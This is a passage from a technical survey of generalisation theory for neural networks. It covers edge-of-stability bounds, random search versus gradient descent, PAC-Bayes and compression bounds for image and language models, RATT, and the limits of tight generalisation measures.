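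Putting this into their earlier guarantee for networks with bounded activations gives

$$R(f_t)-\widehat R(f_t)\le C\,\frac{(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m},$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on the width. The gap is small as long as $t$ is well below $m^{1/4}$. For 10,000 neurons, and ignoring constants, the theorem rules out overfitting up to a time of about 10, while the physics calculation puts its start at around 10,000. Most of the difference comes from treating the fitting errors as if they could all push an output weight in the same direction throughout training. In reality the push becomes much weaker once the signal has been learned.

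The second theorem confirms the two equations for the first stage, for activations that are bounded and sufficiently smooth. The actual weights and test error stay close to the predicted values up to a time of order $(\ln m)^{1/3}$. This is about 2 for 10,000 neurons if the constant is 1, and doubling that time would take $10^{32}$ neurons. The growth of the output weights to order $\sqrt m$, the interpolation threshold and the loss of features are unproved, and rest on the physics calculation and the simulations with Gaussian inputs and one hidden direction.

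### Solutions that a large step size can hold

Unlike gradient flow, real training takes steps of finite size, and that size also limits where it can settle. Near a minimum, along a direction in which the training error has curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the distance grows and gradient descent moves away from the minimum. In experiments with full-batch gradient descent, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it is close to $2/\eta$, and then stays near that value. They called this the edge of stability.

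Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, ask what functions a two-layer ReLU network can compute when its largest curvature is at most $2/\eta$. Their neurons have offsets, $\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle-b_j)$, and the output weights are $a_j$. The curvature limit implies a limit on a weighted version of the path norm:

$$\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_2\;g_j\le\frac1\eta-\frac12+(X+1)\sqrt{\widehat R(f)},$$

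where $X$ is the largest input norm and $\widehat R$ the average squared training error. For a network that interpolates, a step size of 0.01 gives a limit of 99.5 and a step size of 0.1 gives 9.5. Larger steps therefore force the network to be simpler, without any penalty on the weights.

The weight $g_j$ depends on where the neuron's boundary, the hyperplane where it switches on, cuts through the training inputs. Its main factor is the square of the fraction of inputs on one side of the boundary, and $g_j$ takes the smaller of the values for the two sides. A boundary through the middle of the data has a factor of $1/4$. One that separates a single input from 9,999 others has a factor of $10^{-8}$, so the inequality hardly restricts that neuron. Stability therefore stops the network from bending sharply in the middle of the data, but not at the edge.

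Whether stable networks generalise therefore depends on how much of the data lies near the edge. Liang and colleagues divide the input space by depth. A point has depth at least $T$ if every hyperplane through it leaves at least a fraction $T$ of the inputs on each side. In the region of depth at least $T$, the weights $g_j$ cannot be small, so an ordinary path-norm bound applies. Outside that region, Liang and colleagues bound the error by the probability that an input falls there times the largest possible loss.

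For inputs spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, the resulting bound on the gap falls as $n^{-1/(2d+4)}$, up to logarithmic factors. In ten dimensions, halving the bound would take about 17 million times as much data. If the inputs lie on a few flat pieces of dimension $k$ inside a larger space, $k$ replaces $d$ in the exponent, and for $k=2$ halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. These bounds apply to every stable network with bounded outputs, whatever the labels, so no such network can interpolate random labels given enough data of either kind.

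When the inputs lie on a sphere, stability alone does not rule out a network that fits arbitrary labels. Every point of a sphere is at its edge, since a hyperplane can cut off any one training input from all the others. Liang and colleagues construct a network with at most $n$ neurons that fits any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of length 1. For labels $\pm1$, the largest curvature of the loss at this network is at most $1+3/n$, so gradient descent is stable there with almost any step size below 2. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds this network.

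The construction works only if the neurons have offsets. Without them, every boundary passes through the centre of the sphere and leaves about half of an evenly spread sample on each side, and the bound falls roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension. Liang and colleagues also use this geometry to explain why Gaussian noise images are easier to overfit than real photographs. Gaussian vectors in high dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they lie close to a sphere, whereas real images are thought to vary along far fewer directions.

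### Is gradient descent needed at all?

In all of these results, the training method keeps the network simple. An alternative view is that most networks that fit the training data generalise well, so any method that finds one should work. The volume hypothesis is a precise version of this view. Under this hypothesis, if all the weights are redrawn at random until the network fits the training data, the resulting network will usually predict well on new data.

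Experiments have given conflicting results on whether gradient descent generalises better than random search. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that random search generalised about as well as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein disputed the design of these experiments in 2024. In their own experiments, random search did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent. Such experiments have to use small data sets, because random weights have a negligible chance of fitting a large one.

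*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the hypothesis fails in one setting. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from $n$ measurements, each a known weighted sum of its entries. The estimate is a product of weight matrices with an activation function between them, as in a network. The activation must satisfy $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, which holds for tanh and for no activation at all, but not for the ReLU. As the width grows, random search does no better on new measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data.

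By a version of the central limit theorem, the entries of the product in a very wide network with random weights behave like independent Gaussian variables. Conditioning on the measurements then fixes some combinations of the entries and gives no information about the rest. With Gaussian weights, the advantage over a blind draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights does recover the matrix when the network has two layers and no activation, and the measurements are suitable. Alexander and colleagues confirmed the contrast on $5\times5$ matrices of rank 1 with 15 measurements. Depth had the opposite effect to width. A product of many random matrices is close to rank 1, so when the unknown matrix also has rank 1, the probability that random search fails falls in inverse proportion to the depth.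 Alexander and colleagues prove this only for networks without an activation and with normalised weights.

In October 2026 a positive result followed for ReLU networks of any depth. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, draw the weights uniformly from an interval $[-M,M]$, subject to the network fitting every training label to within a small tolerance. They assume that a much smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $k$, computes the true function to within half that tolerance. If the large network has width $W$ and depth $L$, the probability that its prediction on a new input is outside the tolerance is at most of order

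$$\frac{w\,k\,W\,L}{n},$$

up to logarithms. For $W=1{,}000$, $L=10$, $w=10$ and $k=2$, this is $200{,}000/n$, although the network has about ten million weights. With a million examples and constants and logarithms set to 1, the error rate is at most 20%.

The proof compares the volumes of weight space that good and bad networks occupy. The large network can reproduce the small one if $w$ neurons in each layer copy it and the others have strongly negative offsets, so that their ReLUs always output zero. The weights leading out of these other neurons have no effect and can take any value, so only about $wW$ of the $W^2$ weights in a layer (1% in the example) have to lie in narrow ranges. Good networks therefore occupy at least a fraction $q^{-wWL}$ of the weight space, where $1/q$ is the relative width of the narrow ranges. As in the bound for a finite class whose chosen function makes no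 training mistakes, a network with error rate $\epsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Bad networks are thus rare among those that fit once $\epsilon n$ exceeds $wWL\ln q$. The factor $k$ comes from $\ln q$.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the labels. The network must fit these too, and the small network in the proof needs extra neurons to store them. If a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is corrupt, the bound on the error rate is of order $W\rho$ at best. Even with all constants set to 1, the bound is vacuous for a network with 1,000 neurons per layer unless fewer than one label in a thousand is corrupt. The result shows that fitting a few wrong labels need not ruin a random network, but it does not explain good predictions from heavily mislabelled data.

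The two theorems do not contradict each other. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed while the width goes to infinity, and in that limit Madhow and Wang's bound is vacuous because it is proportional to $W$. The activations also differ, which matters for the proof because a ReLU neuron can output zero over a whole range of weights, whereas a linear or tanh neuron does so only if its input is exactly zero. Madhow and Wang's theorem gives an upper bound on the error of random search, which nobody could run on a network of realistic size. Gradient descent may do much better, so the theorem does not show that random search matches it.

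Random search also rejects every network with a positive training error, so it would never return the best network along the path of gradient flow in Montanari and Urbani's model. That network has a test error equal to the noise variance, and its training error is almost as high.

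## Bounds built on the trained network, the prior or the data

If a function class can fit random labels, any bound that has the same value for all its functions is vacuous. A bound can still be informative if its value differs between functions. The value can depend on a prior, chosen before seeing the data, that gives some functions more weight, or on a property of the trained network, such as how far it can be compressed.

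### Unequal weights

Suppose the class is countable, and give every function $f$ a weight $P(f)$ before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1. These weights form the prior. The earlier union bound allowed each of $k$ functions an equal share $\delta/k$ of the failure probability. If we allow $f$ the share $\delta P(f)$ instead, Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

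$$R(f)\le\widehat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Wilson stresses that the prior doesn't have to be realistic and that the training method doesn't have to use it. If the prior is badly chosen, the bound still holds, but it is loose.

File size can be used to define a convenient prior. Suppose a code writes each function $f$ as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If $f$ has a string of $C$ bits, we set $P(f)=2^{-C}$, and these weights sum to at most 1. For codes in which one string can begin another, Wilson uses $\ln(1/P(f))\le C\ln2+2\ln C$. The bound can then be computed from only the training error and the file size.

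Functions that fit random labels remain in the class, but their files must be long. On CIFAR-10, such a function has a gap of about 90 percentage points. The bound also holds for random labels, so $\ln(1/P(f))$ must be at least about 81,000, or 117,000 bits, except in a fraction $\delta$ of samples. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter file, so this bound passes the test that Zhang and colleagues set.

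*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) uses a hypothetical case to show how much compression a useful bound needs. An ImageNet classifier has 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, and compresses to 30 KiB, or 245,760 bits. Then $\ln(1/P)$ is about 170,400. With 1.28 million images and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.258, so the test error is at most $10+25.8=35.8\%$, compared with the true value of 30%. For a file ten times as large, roughly what the paper achieved, the square root is 0.82 and the bound is 92%. This is still below the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes, but it has no practical value.

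The guarantee covers the network decoded from the compressed file. If compression changes the network's predictions, the theorem gives no guarantee for the original network, and we have to measure the training error again on the decoded one.

### Randomised networks

When weights are real numbers, a typical prior gives any single network probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by considering a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. $Q$ can depend on the data, but the prior $P$ cannot. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give a version due to Olivier Catoni. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any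 $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $Q$ satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}R(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\widehat R(f)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

The proof starts from the inequality $\mathbb E_Q\varphi\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_Pe^{\varphi}$, which holds for any function $\varphi$ of $f$. We take $\varphi=\lambda(R(f)-\widehat R(f))$. For a fixed $f$, the average of $e^\varphi$ over samples is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. Because $P$ does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over $f$ drawn from $P$. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb E_Pe^\varphi$ is more than $1/\delta$ times this limit with probability at most $\delta$. Substituting this into the first inequality and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the bound.

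At the best $\lambda$, the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function of a countable class, the bound reduces to the previous one.

For an example with real-valued weights, let $P$ add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the random starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $Q$ add the same noise to the trained weights $\theta$. The divergence is then $\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2/(2s^2)$. If training moves the weights a distance of 10 and $s=0.1$, the divergence is 5,000, and with 50,000 examples the gap is at most 22 percentage points.

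The number of parameters does not appear in this calculation, but it affects the length of the noise vector. In a network with 1.65 million parameters, that length is 128, almost thirteen times the distance the weights moved during training, and the training error must stay low despite the noise. This is possible only if the training error is flat around the trained weights, which is why PAC-Bayes bounds lead to the sharpness measures that did comparatively well in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

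In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used Gaussian distributions over the weights to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. According to Wilson, the bounds were non-vacuous for MNIST but vacuous for a noisy version of it. They apply to the randomised network, not to the single network that training returned.

### Compressed image classifiers

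Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained much smaller bounds by restricting the weights to a linear subspace and rounding them to a limited set of values. Wilson cites their result for CIFAR-10, where a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6%, with probability at least 95%. For a function with no training mistakes, the earlier bound was $(\ln k+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, and here $\ln(1/P)$ replaces $\ln k$. By a rough calculation, a network with no training mistakes on 50,000 images must compress to about 1.5 kilobytes to reach a bound of 16.6%.

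Lotfi and colleagues also argue that a bound meant to explain generalisation should not use a prior fitted to data. One can train a prior on half of the sample and compute the bound on the other half. The resulting bound is valid and can be tight, but largely because the second half serves as a test set.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the leading image bounds depend on training procedures heavily modified to lower the bound. The 16.6% bound is therefore evidence that CIFAR-10 has a good classifier that is very simple, and that modified training finds it, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

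### Language models

Language models raise two further problems. The first is that their usual loss, $-\ln p$ for the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct token, has no upper limit. The remedy is to mix the predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens, which replaces $p$ with $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha/V$. The smoothed model's loss never exceeds $\ln(V/\alpha)$.

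The other problem is that tokens in the same document are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) therefore treated each document as one example. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the bound was non-vacuous only after extreme compression. The compressed GPT-2 models with non-vacuous bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

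*Unlocking Tokens* uses the number of tokens, rather than documents, as the sample size. Given the text before a token, the expected loss of a model fixed in advance minus its actual loss on that token averages to zero. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences, so the tokens need not be independent. Because there are trillions of tokens rather than millions of documents, much milder compression is enough for a non-vacuous bound, and the paper reports such bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

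Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened this bound. Let a model have $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, and round each parameter to $b$ bits. Up to a negligible term, the complexity per token is $c=(N/D)\,b\ln2$. The loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original by at most

$$c\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt c+\sqrt{2c}+\text{(increase in training loss from rounding)},$$

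where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The third term is the cost of smoothing.

Finzi and colleagues give typical values for a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For $b=3$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, $c$ is about $1/9$ and $\ln V$ about 11. The four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, so the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8. This is nearly twice the training loss, but it is far from vacuous, since guessing uniformly gives a loss of 11. With Azuma's inequality, the first term would be about 2.6 instead of 1.2.

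Many models train on more tokens per parameter than this, which tightens the bound. For the earlier model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the same formula with $b=3$ gives about 0.06 nats plus the loss from rounding.

The expected loss in these bounds is the average over new tokens that follow contexts from the training data, not the loss on new documents. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the two losses needs more study.

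They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, rounded to 4 bits, at checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed. The bound on the loss fell as the models grew. The two dominant terms, $c\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2c}$, stay constant when $N/D$ and $b$ do, so the improvement comes from the training loss, the variation $\Sigma$ and the rounding error. The last two contribute only a fraction of a nat.

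A different way of measuring complexity predicts a larger improvement. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits each token using the current model's predictions, and both then train on it. At the end the receiver has the data and the trained model, at a total cost equal to the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the cost of encoding the data with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model:

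$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big[\text{loss on token }k\text{ when first seen}-\text{loss on token }k\text{ after training}\big].$$

For Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as $\sqrt N$, whereas a count of bits grows as $N$. The estimate was larger than the count at the sizes Finzi and colleagues tested, but it should become smaller somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. If the trend continues, the complexity per token shrinks as models and data grow together. They note that the training curve shows that the complexity is low, but not why.

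### Adding random labels to the training set

Training on random labels alone cannot give an upper bound on complexity, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) found in *RATT* that training on a mix of random and true labels can give an upper bound on test error.

Take $n$ correctly labelled examples and $m$ unlabelled ones, with $m<n$ and two possible labels. Label the second group by coin tosses and train on everything together. Let $\widehat R_S$ be the error of the trained classifier on the clean examples and $\widehat R_{\text{rand}}$ its error on the randomly labelled ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

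$$R(f)\le\widehat R_S+(1-2\widehat R_{\text{rand}})+\Big(\sqrt2\,\widehat R_{\text{rand}}+2+\frac m{2n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

About half of the random labels are wrong. A method that minimises the training error rate fits these wrong labels at least as well, up to chance, as it would fit wrong labels on new examples. With two classes, a classifier disagrees with a wrong label exactly when its answer is right, so its error on new wrong labels is $1-R(f)$. Its error on the wrong labels in the training set is therefore at most about $1-R(f)$, so a high error there implies a low test error. Nobody knows which random labels are wrong, but the classifier's error on the correct half is about $\widehat R_S$, so its error on the wrong half is about $2\widehat R_{\text{rand}}-\widehat R_S$.

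Suppose there are 40,000 examples with clean labels and 8,000 with random labels, and the classifier gets 2% of the clean labels and 47% of the random labels wrong. For $\delta=0.05$ the bound is $2+6+6.5=14.5\%$. If the classifier fits all the random labels, the bound is above 100%.

The term $1-2\widehat R_{\text{rand}}$ is the correlation between the trained classifier and the random labels. Rademacher complexity is the largest such correlation in the class, so the term exceeds it by at most a small statistical error. The term can be small even if the class can fit any labels, as long as the trained classifier has not fitted the random ones.

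Garg and colleagues prove the theorem for exact minimisation of the error rate and, under a stability condition, a similar one for linear models trained by gradient descent. For deep networks they have to assume that training fits the wrong labels in the sample at least as well as new wrong labels. They do not prove this assumption, but it is plausible, and the resulting bound held in every experiment.

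Their networks usually fitted the clean labels first, so stopping early gave useful bounds. On a set of film reviews, the bound guaranteed 79.8% accuracy for the language model BERT, whose test accuracy was 88.0%. The bound is weaker with ten classes. In the table below, the second column leaves out the allowance for chance (30.7 percentage points at $\delta=0.1$), and the third subtracts it. The last column gives the best accuracy from training on the clean data alone.

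| Network | Guarantee without allowance | Full guarantee | Test accuracy | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

The method certifies the trained network itself, without compression or added noise, but that network was trained on some wrong labels. If the 8,000 extra examples in the earlier calculation had true labels, one could use them as a test set and estimate the error to within 1.4 points. Garg and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly when labelled test data are unavailable.

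### Measuring the features a network has learned

A prior can also produce bounds for individual networks with real-valued weights, without randomising them. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the prior probability of a single function with that of a small ball around it. If $B(f,\varepsilon)$ contains all functions within distance $\varepsilon$ of $f$, the gap is at most of order

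$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(1/P(B(f,\varepsilon))\big)}{n}}$$

plus a small term for the failure probability. One can choose the best $\varepsilon$ separately for each trained network. A larger ball has more prior probability but describes the function less precisely.

For a fully connected network, Li and Xu estimate the logarithm from the features, which are the outputs of each layer on the training inputs. A change in a layer's weights matters only in directions along which its input features vary. If $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $r_l$ the effective number of such directions, the logarithm is at most about $\sum_l(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l$, up to logarithmic factors. They call the precise version the Riemannian dimension. If most of the features' variation lies in a few directions, the norms of the weights enter the bound only through logarithms, whereas older bounds multiply the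 norms together.

In their widest MNIST network, with up to 4,096 neurons per layer, the inputs to the last six layers had between 12 and 22 effective directions. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but if its inputs have 12 effective directions, it adds only about 98,000 to the sum, before logarithmic factors.

The table shows the smallest and largest networks on each task. The fourth column is the square root of the Riemannian dimension divided by the number of training images, so it shows the size of the bound if all constants are 1.

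| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Size of bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 33 | 0.0205 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 28 | 0.0210 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 13 | 0.0752 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 7.2 | 0.0576 |

Larger networks generally have a lower dimension, although it rises between ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. A parameter count could not show this trend. The gap also falls with network size on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it does not follow the dimension. The values are vacuous in all four rows, and in three of them the dimension is larger than the number of parameters.

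There is also a theoretical difficulty, because Li and Xu's main theorem depends on how the features vary over the whole distribution, which we cannot observe. To use only the training inputs, they need the sample to reveal all the important directions of the features for every network in the class at once. They leave open whether this holds under natural conditions.

### Considering only the networks that training visits

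A third kind of bound restricts the class to the set $W_S$ of weights that training passes through on the sample $S$. Leroux and colleagues show that most of these bounds have the same form. With high probability, the largest gap in $W_S$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of }W_S+\text{dependence of }W_S\text{ on }S+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound needs the dependence term. If $W_S$ contained only the final network, its complexity would be zero even if that network had memorised the training set. The bound would then have to come entirely from how much information the final weights contain about the data.

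Some recent bounds measure complexity by the shape of the path the weights take during training. One such measure, $E_\alpha$, is the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, in the shortest tree connecting all the visited points. A path that stays in a few tight clusters has a small $E_\alpha$. The bounds also include a dependence term, an information-theoretic quantity that, according to Leroux and colleagues, nobody can usefully bound for stochastic gradient descent or Adam on deep networks.

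*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces this term with a stability constant $\beta_n$. Roughly, if one training example changes, every network on the old path must have a counterpart on the new path whose loss differs by at most $\beta_n$ on average. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap on the path is then at most

$$\beta_n^{1/3}\Big(4+2\,\mathbb E\sqrt{2\ln(1+KE_\alpha)}\Big),$$

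where $K$ depends on the sample size and on how steeply the loss changes with the weights. If $\beta_n=1/50{,}000$ and the logarithm is 10, the bound is 0.35. It applies to every network on the path, so it remains valid whenever training stops.

Like uniform stability, the constant $\beta_n$ has the same value for random labels as for true ones, which limits how small the bound can be for a method that fits random labels. If the gap on random labels is 0.9 and the logarithm is 10, then $\beta_n^{1/3}$ must be at least 0.07, and the bound for true labels is at least 0.28, however simple the path. A bound of 0.28 would not be vacuous, but it is twice the gap of 0.14 that Zhang and colleagues measured for Inception.

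### Why no such bound can always be tight

A bound can be valid for every distribution and still be far too large for most of them. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for an overparameterised class, no formula that uses only the training set and the learned function can be close to the true test error in all cases.

Suppose the class shatters $d$ points, the points are labelled by coin tosses, and the learner sees $n\le d/2$ random examples. One algorithm always returns the same fixed function, which happens to be the true labelling, so its test error is zero. A second algorithm returns a random function among those that fit the sample. Its labels on the unseen points are random, so its test error is at least about $(d-n)/(2d)$. In both cases the learned function agrees with the sample and looks random elsewhere.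 A formula that uses only the sample and the learned function therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and its estimate of the test error must be wrong by at least about $(d-n)/(4d)$ in one of them. The two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs shatters 50,000 points, so with 10,000 examples this error is at least about 0.2.

This argument applies to norms, margins and file sizes, which are the same in both cases. A compression bound is valid for the first algorithm but very loose, because a random labelling has no short description.

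Knowing the learning algorithm sometimes helps to estimate its test error, but not always. Gastpar and colleagues consider functions that add up multiples of some input coordinates modulo 11, which gives 11 classes. Any two of these functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. An algorithm that favours some of them is therefore either exactly right or almost always wrong, and with fewer examples than coordinates, one often cannot tell which from the sample. For some true function, even an estimate based on a full description of the algorithm then differs from the test error by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4. The error of the algorithms in this theorem is hard to estimate because they do well on the functions they favour.

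Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a tight bound must state which distributions or algorithms it is for. They also acknowledge that a bound may not need to be tight everywhere, since it is easy to check whether it is tight for a particular trained network. The theorem allows compression bounds to be tight on photographs and text if the true functions there have short descriptions, but that would be a property of the data, which the bound does not establish.

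### Certifying a low error and explaining it

Wilson argues that these results remove most of the mystery. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that increases with the power of $x$, can fit pure noise exactly, yet it fits simple data with a simple curve. Gaussian processes, a much older kind of model, reproduce the results of Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because a flexible class with a preference for simple functions is enough to explain such behaviour, and PAC-Bayes and countable-class bounds, which are decades old, describe it precisely.

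*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, tells the same history as a failure. It defines deep learning theory as the attempt to derive generalisation bounds that explain how networks trained by stochastic gradient descent behave in practice, and argues that the random-label experiments ended optimism about it. In the comments, the author supports more theoretical research but doesn't expect the classical approach to work. The author compares that approach to Lord Kelvin's estimate of the sun's age, which was far too low because nobody yet knew about nuclear energy. More work on classical mechanics would not have corrected the estimate. One commenter replies that VC dimension is only one part of theory, and that newer approaches, such as the analysis of very wide networks, have their own accounts of generalisation.

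In both accounts, VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class do not explain why these networks generalise. The experiments with weight decay do not rule out an explanation based on weight-norm bounds, although the essay concludes that they do. The better evidence against these bounds is that they are large and that they grew with the sample size in Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements.

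Wilson's account shows that a compressible network with low training error must generalise, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks. Wilson suggests that flat solutions, which are easier to compress, take up a growing share of the weight space as networks get larger, but calls the question open.

A test set certifies a network's error better than any of these bounds. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 determine the error of any network to within about 1.2 percentage points, and the network does not have to be compressed or trained differently. But Gastpar and colleagues note that such a measurement gives little insight into why a method works, whereas a good bound could predict how the method behaves under other conditions.

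RATT can certify a network without explaining why it generalises. The certificate relies on the network having fitted the true labels before the random ones, but Garg and colleagues say their theory does not guarantee that this will happen. An explanation requires studying the training process, as Montanari and Urbani do in their model.
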